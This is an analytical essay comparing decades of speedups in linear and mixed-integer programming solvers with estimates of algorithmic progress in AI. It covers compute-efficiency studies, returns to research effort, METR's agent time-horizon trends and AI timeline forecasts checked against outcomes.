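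In an influential 2024 study of hundreds of language models, Anson Ho and others estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months. They found that the computing power developers used grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. Parker Whitfill later argued that the efficiency figure might be about ten times too high. Bigger models also tended to use better methods, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in a statistical fit.

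Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b.

Here k measures how much capability increases with computing power, and b measures the quality of the methods. To separate k from improvements in methods, the estimate used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer using last year's methods would therefore need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, the computing power to reach the same capability as one using this year's methods.

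That sixfold figure is rough because it rests on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. By the same method, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and would have risen by about 0.3 with computing power held constant. Better methods therefore accounted for slightly more than half the progress, close to their share for MIP solvers.

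Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. If analysts overestimate the computation behind a model, they underestimate b in the equation above and credit computing power with gains that came from methods. Kaplan can see figures that outsiders can't, so his statement is valuable but hard to check.

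Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Computing power and ideas are hard to separate as causes of progress, because researchers need computers to find out which ideas work.

Most estimates also cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the reinforcement learning that developers then use to teach the model to reason, write code and use tools. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though each answer cost much more.

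### Innovations whose value grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, who had also worked on the 2024 study, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold figure. They took a small language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an older kind of network, cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another, as the components of a MIP solver do. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

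Small models therefore account for very little of the supposed gain. The rest appears only in large training runs and comes mainly from two changes.

The larger one was the replacement of LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, by Transformers, which can process a whole passage at once during training. Performance improves faster with added computation in a Transformer than in an LSTM, so the reduction in computation grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The reduction was about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017, and extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives 352-fold even for an early Transformer recipe.

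The other change was in how developers divide a larger computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of the increase into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. The two approaches give similar results for small models, but the difference grows with model size. At 2023 budgets, the correction was equivalent to increasing the computing budget about 3.7-fold.

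Improvements that help equally at every size contribute a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings. In Bixby's CPLEX series, the two biggest of eleven upgrades accounted for 39%, so progress in language models looks more concentrated than in MIP solvers.

These figures extrapolate a long way, from scaling experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. When the researchers varied the assumed difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the total changed, but the same two changes still accounted for most of it. The reconstructed total is also smaller, by a factor of 6.5, than the 22,000 it was meant to explain.

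Better training data may fill some of that gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took public training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every combination of the two. At a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues had allowed at most a factor of three for data. But Patel and Han's experiment was also small, so it can't measure gains that only appear in large runs.

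The speedup of LP solvers also depends on problem size. From 1997 to 2001, it averaged 2.3-fold but exceeded 20-fold on the largest models. In both fields, part of the apparent steady improvement over time comes from people moving to larger problems, where existing improvements have a larger effect.

In the earlier example, the new solver's work rises by 10% with each added variable, while the old solver's work doubles. If customers' models grow by ten variables a year, the measured speedup over the old solver rises about 400-fold every year, even if nobody changes the new solver.

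Gundlach and colleagues find this effect in language models. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. Exponential growth against an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over current models.

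If the methods look better because budgets are larger, algorithmic progress would slow when budgets stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T. If T is 10 and A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability increases 100-fold under the usual model but stays the same under the alternative until the developer buys more computing power.

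The same paper offers a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for different ideas and find them. LP offers some support for this, because chip makers' shift towards parallel hardware eventually led researchers to methods that suited it, although this took more than a decade.

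### Doublings of output for each doubling of effort

Economists who study research have a standard equation for how effort turns into progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software and I is the research effort going into it. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. The exponent λ describes how much additional effort speeds up progress, and would be below 1 if researchers tended to duplicate one another's work. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

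The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. In the simplest case, where λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the work ever done on a solver would then make it four times faster if r is 2, and 1.4 times faster if r is 0.5. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which gives a quick way to estimate it.

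| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Quick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |

The ranges for all fields but chess are 90% intervals.

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing games, and Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day and output by 255 readings of playing strength. They converted strength into speed, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year from 2013 to 2024, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The quick estimate for chess is almost three times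 the careful one, so the estimates in the other rows may also be unreliable.

For each of those, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress over the whole period. They combined it with a broad prior distribution whose median for r was 1, so their LP estimate of 1.08 partly reflects that prior.

The SAT estimate is weaker still, because its rate of progress was assumed rather than measured. Fichte and colleagues had concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law and assigned SAT solvers a two-year doubling time as well. SAT still has the highest r in the table, above computer vision with its nine-month doubling time, because its research effort grew more slowly. The quick estimates imply that the number of SAT researchers grew by about 8% a year and the number in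 computer vision by about 64%.

Research effort is hard to measure in these fields. Erdil and colleagues counted everyone who had published a paper on the subject. For LP, this count includes a farm economist who uses a solver to plan crops but leaves out an engineer at Gurobi who publishes nothing. Effort also both causes progress and responds to it. Bixby could not get funding for LP research in 1987, when people thought the field was finished, and talented people arrived after Karmarkar's paper made it look promising. Simply comparing the growth rates of effort and progress therefore can't show which was driving the other.

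The choice of solver study matters at least as much. For LP, Erdil and colleagues used the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, and their quick estimate of 1.51 implies that the number of LP authors grew by about 7.3% a year. The table holds that growth in effort constant and varies only the speedup.

| Speedup put in | Period | Quick estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| None, LP (Bixby's report of a stall) | 2004–2015 | 0 |
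| 9, LP (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1.5 |
| 50, MIP (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 2.7 |
| 68, MIP (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 3.6 |
| 3,300, LP (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 7.0 |
| 29,000, MIP (Bixby, chained) | 1991–2007 | 8.8 |

The true growth in effort surely differed between these periods, and MIP has its own researchers, so none of the new values is a serious estimate. But r can be anywhere from 0 to 9 depending on which respectable solver study an analyst picks, so any single value is weak evidence. Even Lodi and Bixby, who tested the same two versions of CPLEX, got results that imply values of r more than a factor of two apart.

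### When AI does the research

The value of r matters because of what would happen if AI models did the research themselves. Suppose that they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, so that making the software twice as efficient also doubles the research effort. I is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

(growth rate of A) = constant × A^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. With λ set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At the LP estimate of 1.08, that factor is 0.95, so doublings speed up only slightly. The LP range is wide enough that the solver record is compatible with both slowing and accelerating progress. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 8.5 times as long as the previous one, and progress soon nearly stops. At the top, each takes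 0.63 times as long, and the equation predicts an explosion.

Forecasters still have to choose a value for their models. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25, based on the estimates for computer vision, chess and other software. It derives a diminishing-returns exponent from that default and allows for uncertainty of about a factor of ten in the exponent.

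Gains that depend on scale make the true value of r lower than past estimates. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that those estimates come from years when training budgets were growing fast, so they include gains that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't have delivered. In a software intelligence explosion, AI research on software alone would produce runaway improvement while hardware stayed nearly constant.

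Davidson thinks the correction is small, and shows how a company could calculate it, using invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. If the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the gain is 2.5-fold. He expects a smaller difference in practice because companies probably make such comparisons every few months, so computing power has less time to grow between them.

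Even a small correction can matter near the threshold. In Davidson's example, the gain falls by 24%, from 1.74 doublings to 1.32. The same reduction would take *GATE*'s default from 1.25 to 0.95, turning the predicted acceleration into a slowdown. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the real calculation.

METR staff gathered some direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research by examining Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal test results, computing budgets and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

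METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

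METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. The redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

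The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

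The Epoch data fit the first half of that account. Ho and colleagues found that progress among leading models became 1.95 times faster from about April 2024, though this result should be treated with caution because their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speedup resembles that of CPLEX 6.5, a large gain from adopting a method that already existed, and it gives no reason to expect another large gain. METR partly agrees, since it thinks that causes other than AI were more important in late 2025. It disagrees about what has happened since then, but most of its evidence for that is not public.

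Whether the solver record applies to AI depends on this disagreement. Solver developers never had a research workforce that improved with their product. A faster solver shortened their test runs, but it couldn't invent a cutting plane, and LLMs have only recently begun to write parts of solvers. When LP software stalled in 2004, the stall didn't make its developers any less able to improve it. A forecaster who expects the same pattern of jumps and stalls from AI has to believe either that AI will add little to research or that new ideas will become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. A forecaster who expects acceleration has to believe that r stays above 1 when computing power is scarce, which no solver study has tested.

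Computing power may limit progress more than research effort does. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation whose value grows with scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers may have to run a large experiment to recognize its value. More or faster researchers would still need the computing power to run it. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

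More people could have shortened some delays in solver progress but not others. They would probably have shortened the long wait before developers made good use of Gomory's cuts, but extra programmers in 2004 could not have supplied the graphics processors that first-order methods needed.

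## Forecasts checked against what happened

A forecaster in 2004 could not have known that graphics processors would one day matter to LP. The obvious alternative was to extend the trend, and enough time has passed to check how well that would have worked. The errors are easiest to compare in doublings. A forecast of an eightfold speedup is two doublings too high if the actual speedup is twofold.

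### Linear programming

In 1985 most people in the field would have forecast faster machines but no better algorithms. Bixby measured a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms between 1988 and 2004, so that forecast would have been 11.7 doublings too low. His figure may overstate the algorithmic progress, because it starts from the first release of a new product, and the best programs of 1985 may have been faster than that release. But even if a factor of ten came from catching up with those programs, the forecast would still have been more than eight doublings too low.

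In 2004, a forecaster extrapolating from Bixby's results would have predicted another 3,300-fold speedup by 2020. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold speedup over a slightly longer period, from about 2001 to 2020, so the forecast would have been 8.5 doublings too high.

The difference in LPs between the two studies can't explain much of the miss. Koch and colleagues mostly took their LPs from benchmarks of problems that were hard for solvers, and they think this choice favoured the new software. Time limits hardly matter either, because the old solvers finished 56 of the 60 LPs within a day and, given enough time and memory, solved every one that the new solvers could. A collection of much larger LPs would probably have shown more progress, since the switch to 64-bit computing let solvers use far more memory, but it would have had to show almost 370 times more to match the forecast.

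A forecast based only on the most recent data would have done better. From 1997 to 2001, LP software became 2.3 times faster on typical models. Extending that rate over twenty years gives a 64-fold speedup, 2.8 doublings too high. In 2015, however, the same rule would have predicted no progress, because LP algorithms had been stalled for eleven years. Simplex methods then became about three times faster on large models by 2022, and first-order methods on graphics processors overtook them on the largest models.

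### Mixed-integer programs

The 13-month doubling time for MIPs implied a speedup of about 360,000 times over twenty years. Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of 50 times, which is 12.8 fewer doublings.

This comparison is much weaker than the one for LP. The 50-fold speedup leaves out newly solvable problems, which made up 62% of the benchmark (149 instances), while the chained series behind the 13-month figure includes them. The 13-month rate also uses data up to 2012, so it already covers about half of the period it is supposed to forecast.

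Lodi's direct comparison of CPLEX releases is a fairer starting point. His 68-fold speedup corresponds to a doubling every 32 months, or about 180-fold over twenty years. He counted each failed run as taking the full time limit, a little over eight hours. With failed runs counted the same way, Koch and colleagues' speedup was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. The forecast of 180-fold falls between these two figures, so by this measure the MIP trend roughly held. The match is loose because the periods overlap by about six years and Lodi's collection included models that neither release could solve.

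CPLEX's history allows a test within a single series of releases. In 1998, a forecaster who had just seen version 6.5's tenfold jump could have extrapolated from CPLEX's doubling time of under nine months and predicted at least a 4,000-fold speedup by 2007. The actual speedup was about 30-fold, assuming again that this figure belongs to Bixby's chained series.

A forecaster who used data only up to version 6.0 would have calculated a doubling time of about 13 months and predicted a 360-fold speedup by 2007. The actual speedup from that version was about 300-fold, including the jump. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on dating version 6.0 to 1998, and dating it to 1997 would raise the forecast to about 2,000-fold. But the forecaster with more data still did worse, because the extra data point was a one-off gain that looked like part of the growth rate.

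In 2012 Bixby wrote that MIP progress "shows no signs of stopping". It did continue, but more slowly. At 13 months per doubling, Gurobi should have become at least 13 times faster in the next four years, but its next two versions together made it about 4.6 times faster.

| Forecast | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 1985, no further gains | 1 | 3,300 | 11.7 too low |
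| LP, 2001, extending 1997–2001 | 64 | 9 | 2.8 too high |
| LP, 2004, extending 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 9 | 8.5 too high |
| LP, 2015, extending the stall | 1 | 3, on large models | 1.6 too low |
| MIP, 1998, before CPLEX 6.5 | 360 | 300 | 0.3 too high |
| MIP, 1998, after CPLEX 6.5 | 4,000 | 30 | 7.1 too high |
| MIP, 2001, doubling every 13 months | 360,000 | 50, plus 149 newly solvable instances | at most 12.8 too high |
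| MIP, 2012, doubling every 13 months | 13 | 4.6 | 1.5 too high |

Extrapolating from recent data instead of the long-run trend would have made forecasts more accurate for linear programming (LP) in 2001 but less accurate for mixed-integer programming (MIP) in 1998, so neither method is reliable.

### AI agents

Most of the solver forecasts were too high, but the best-known forecast for AI agents was too low. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of 56 minutes. At that rate, the best model nine months later should have reached 137 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, about twice as long. METR measured both models on its original task suite, so changes in the tasks can't explain the difference. METR had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and a four-month doubling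 time would have given 266 minutes.

The gap then widened. Starting from an hour in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives eight hours by November 2026. Faisal reports a work week, or about 40 hours, for the best models, 2.3 doublings more. This comparison is less certain because METR has changed its tasks twice since then, and the first change alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a probabilistic forecast and then revisited it in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

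By March 5, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

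The 40-hour work week reported in November is near the top of her January range and less than half of her March guess, so her first forecast was probably too low and her second may turn out to be too high. The comparison is rough because the November figure comes from the new task suite. The change of tasks probably also explains why going from 12 hours in February to 40 in November implies a doubling every five months, slower than the 3.6 months that Faisal cites from the same update.

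Some forecasts for AI have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made many numerical predictions about AI progress through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% estimate weights every category equally, but weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the same data.

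### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, up to November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a × date + b)).

The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, came out at June 6, 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper but found an inflection point far in the future.

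The two teams got different answers largely because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in its original units, where the same error is more than two hours for GPT-5 but only seconds for GPT-2. Their curve therefore follows the newest models closely and is barely affected by the early ones. On that scale, progress from late 2024 to late 2025 looks like a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve.

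Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because their curve was designed to minimize that error and METR's was not.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the original suite, METR measured 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 138 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), so the June inflection point implies a ceiling of very roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already at 4.8 hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, which it now puts at about 12 hours, well above the simple S-curve's implied ceiling.

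Ge and colleagues' main model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. The first is base ability, which comes from larger models and more data. The second is the ability to reason at length, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

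They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, which multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls each time a component levels off, and it flattens after the last one does. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the old ones.

That reasonably describes how CPLEX improved, first through the dual simplex method and later through cutting planes. But the theorem implies that growth should already have slowed when base ability levelled off, whereas METR's doubling time shortened. The full model can accommodate this because it adds reasoning abruptly, as a new component.

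The full model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July 3, 2026, then flattened. Extending that line from the 2025 models gives five to seven hours for July. By May, METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the November update showed no plateau. Changes in the task suite explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Ge and colleagues had said they were offering an alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and had asked that later data be used to choose between the models.

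METR considers the ceiling of a fitted S-curve unstable, and a small example shows why. If the horizon is 1 hour at the start, 2 hours after six months, and y hours after a year, the S-curve through those points has a ceiling of 4 / (4 − y) hours.

| Third measurement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.99 hours | 400 hours |
| 4 hours | none |

Raising the third measurement from 3.5 to 3.9 hours, an 11% change, makes the ceiling five times higher. METR's measurements are much less precise than that, so they can't rule out a nearby ceiling either.

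*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* projects when AI models will reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month. The table shows the projected date for each of the four trend shapes, which fit METR's existing data about equally well.

| Shape of the trend | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
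| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Levelling off | almost never | |

Requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen month-long task moves the date predicted by the exponential to October 2030. Two METR-affiliated commenters disputed the 80% results. One had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the post's were much shorter, so October 2030 may be too late.

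### How timeline models produce a date

The AI Futures Project's timeline model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters chose the time horizon that such an AI would need. They then used METR's data to estimate how the horizon grows with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. This let them project when effective compute would be high enough to reach the chosen horizon.

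Much of the answer depends on one parameter, d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d) months.

The model counts effective compute instead of months, but the arithmetic is the same. If the first doubling takes 4 months (T = 4) and each later one takes 0.92 times as long as the one before (d = 0.92), five doublings take 17 months, compared with 20 months if d is 1. The two are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Yet at 0.92 the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, while at 1 it has grown about 6,000-fold by then and never becomes infinite.

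*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* tested this on the AI Futures Project's own model. Changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to match the 2027 scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They came to prefer measuring coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how fast the uplift minus 1 doubles and extrapolate that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next doubling brings them to 2 times and the one after that to 3.

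Uplift is hard to measure too. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to join its controlled experiment, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The experiment therefore probably understated the effect. Surveying engineers avoids that problem, but they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot in one year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times faster, an acceleration that came five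 months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

The November update concentrates on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such an AI and no human researchers would do better than one with the best human researchers and no AI. The authors used several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
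|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

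The authors all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them extend a recent acceleration at one company, and METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the forecasts. The full model's date is especially sensitive to that report. It comes from simulating many possible futures and discarding those without a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. The original model gave that speedup a very low probability, so the surviving simulations are unusual. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter has kept the wrong simulations, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. The date also gets later when the simulations must match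 an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May. The model's developers looked for reasons it had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa built a simpler model in February 2026, partly to avoid relying on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its two equations are

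growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)
f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v).

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so human labour is twice as effective if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as effective if it does 99%. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases after that. The exponents α, ζ and β set the returns to labour and computing power, and how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.

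A simplified calculation shows how these equations turn a trend into a date. Kwa assumes AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. If the share was a third and v has a middling value, reaching 99% requires about 3.6 million times more effective compute. Kwa assumes software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the increase takes just under six years, which gives late 2031. The fastest value of v that Kwa considers gives early 2029, and the slowest gives late 2034.

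The full model also includes slower growth in computing power and labour after 2029, which makes the date later, and the boost to research from automation, which makes it earlier. Its median date is in the second half of 2032. Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative, such as that AI never does all of the research, and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

Kwa would like to test the model against earlier years but thinks this is probably impossible. The model is mainly about the effect of automation on AI research, and there was very little automation before 2025. The AI Futures Project's model has the same problem, so neither has a track record comparable to that of the solver forecasts above.

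### The case for each direction

People who extrapolate the trend point out that it has held since 2019 and that METR sees no sign of it flattening. Nguyen and Fithian note that the statistical model used to estimate each time horizon doesn't use the release date, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method. Kwa adds that developers have already found several ways to turn computing power into ability, including larger training runs, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and longer reasoning. Finding one or two more could keep progress going.

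People who expect the trend to bend upward usually cite automated research as the reason. Cotra offers a different reason, which is that longer tasks are easier to divide. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to split, and a project that takes years nearly always has to be. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. The measured horizon would then rise sharply with little further improvement in the models.

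Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that they never fully write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But agents cost little to run and don't tire of repetitive work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

The case for a slowdown starts with limits on inputs. Reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost. When it used a small part of the training budget, a developer could scale it up tenfold at little extra cost. Once it takes up half the budget, its share can at most double unless the whole budget grows. In February, before their latest update, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training computation and human labour to slow, leaving aside any help from AI. In Kwa's version of a "wall", growth in these inputs slows around 2030, no new kind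 of model appears, and there is nothing else worth using computing power on.

Progress may also be limited to tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. If progress is limited in this way, METR's trend could continue on automatically scored tasks while agents improved much more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

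### From a work week to a work year

The following projection illustrates how much the assumptions matter and is not a forecast. It starts from the most recent figure, a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, and shows when the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) and a year of work (2,000 hours), which are 2.1 and 5.6 doublings from that figure.

One pair of rows adds an immediate two-year stall. Another adds an immediate tenfold jump, about the size of the gain from CPLEX 6.5.

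| Path from November 2026 | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| Two-year stall, then every 3.6 months | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| Two-year stall, then every 7 months | February 2030 | March 2032 |
| Tenfold jump, then every 3.6 months | at once | July 2027 |
| Tenfold jump, then every 7 months | at once | March 2028 |

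The projected date for a year of work ranges from July 2027 to March 2032. A stall as long as the one in LP, about eleven years, would delay it to 2039 even at the faster doubling time. Every path in the table reaches a month of work before March 2030, the deadline implied by METR's original prediction that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

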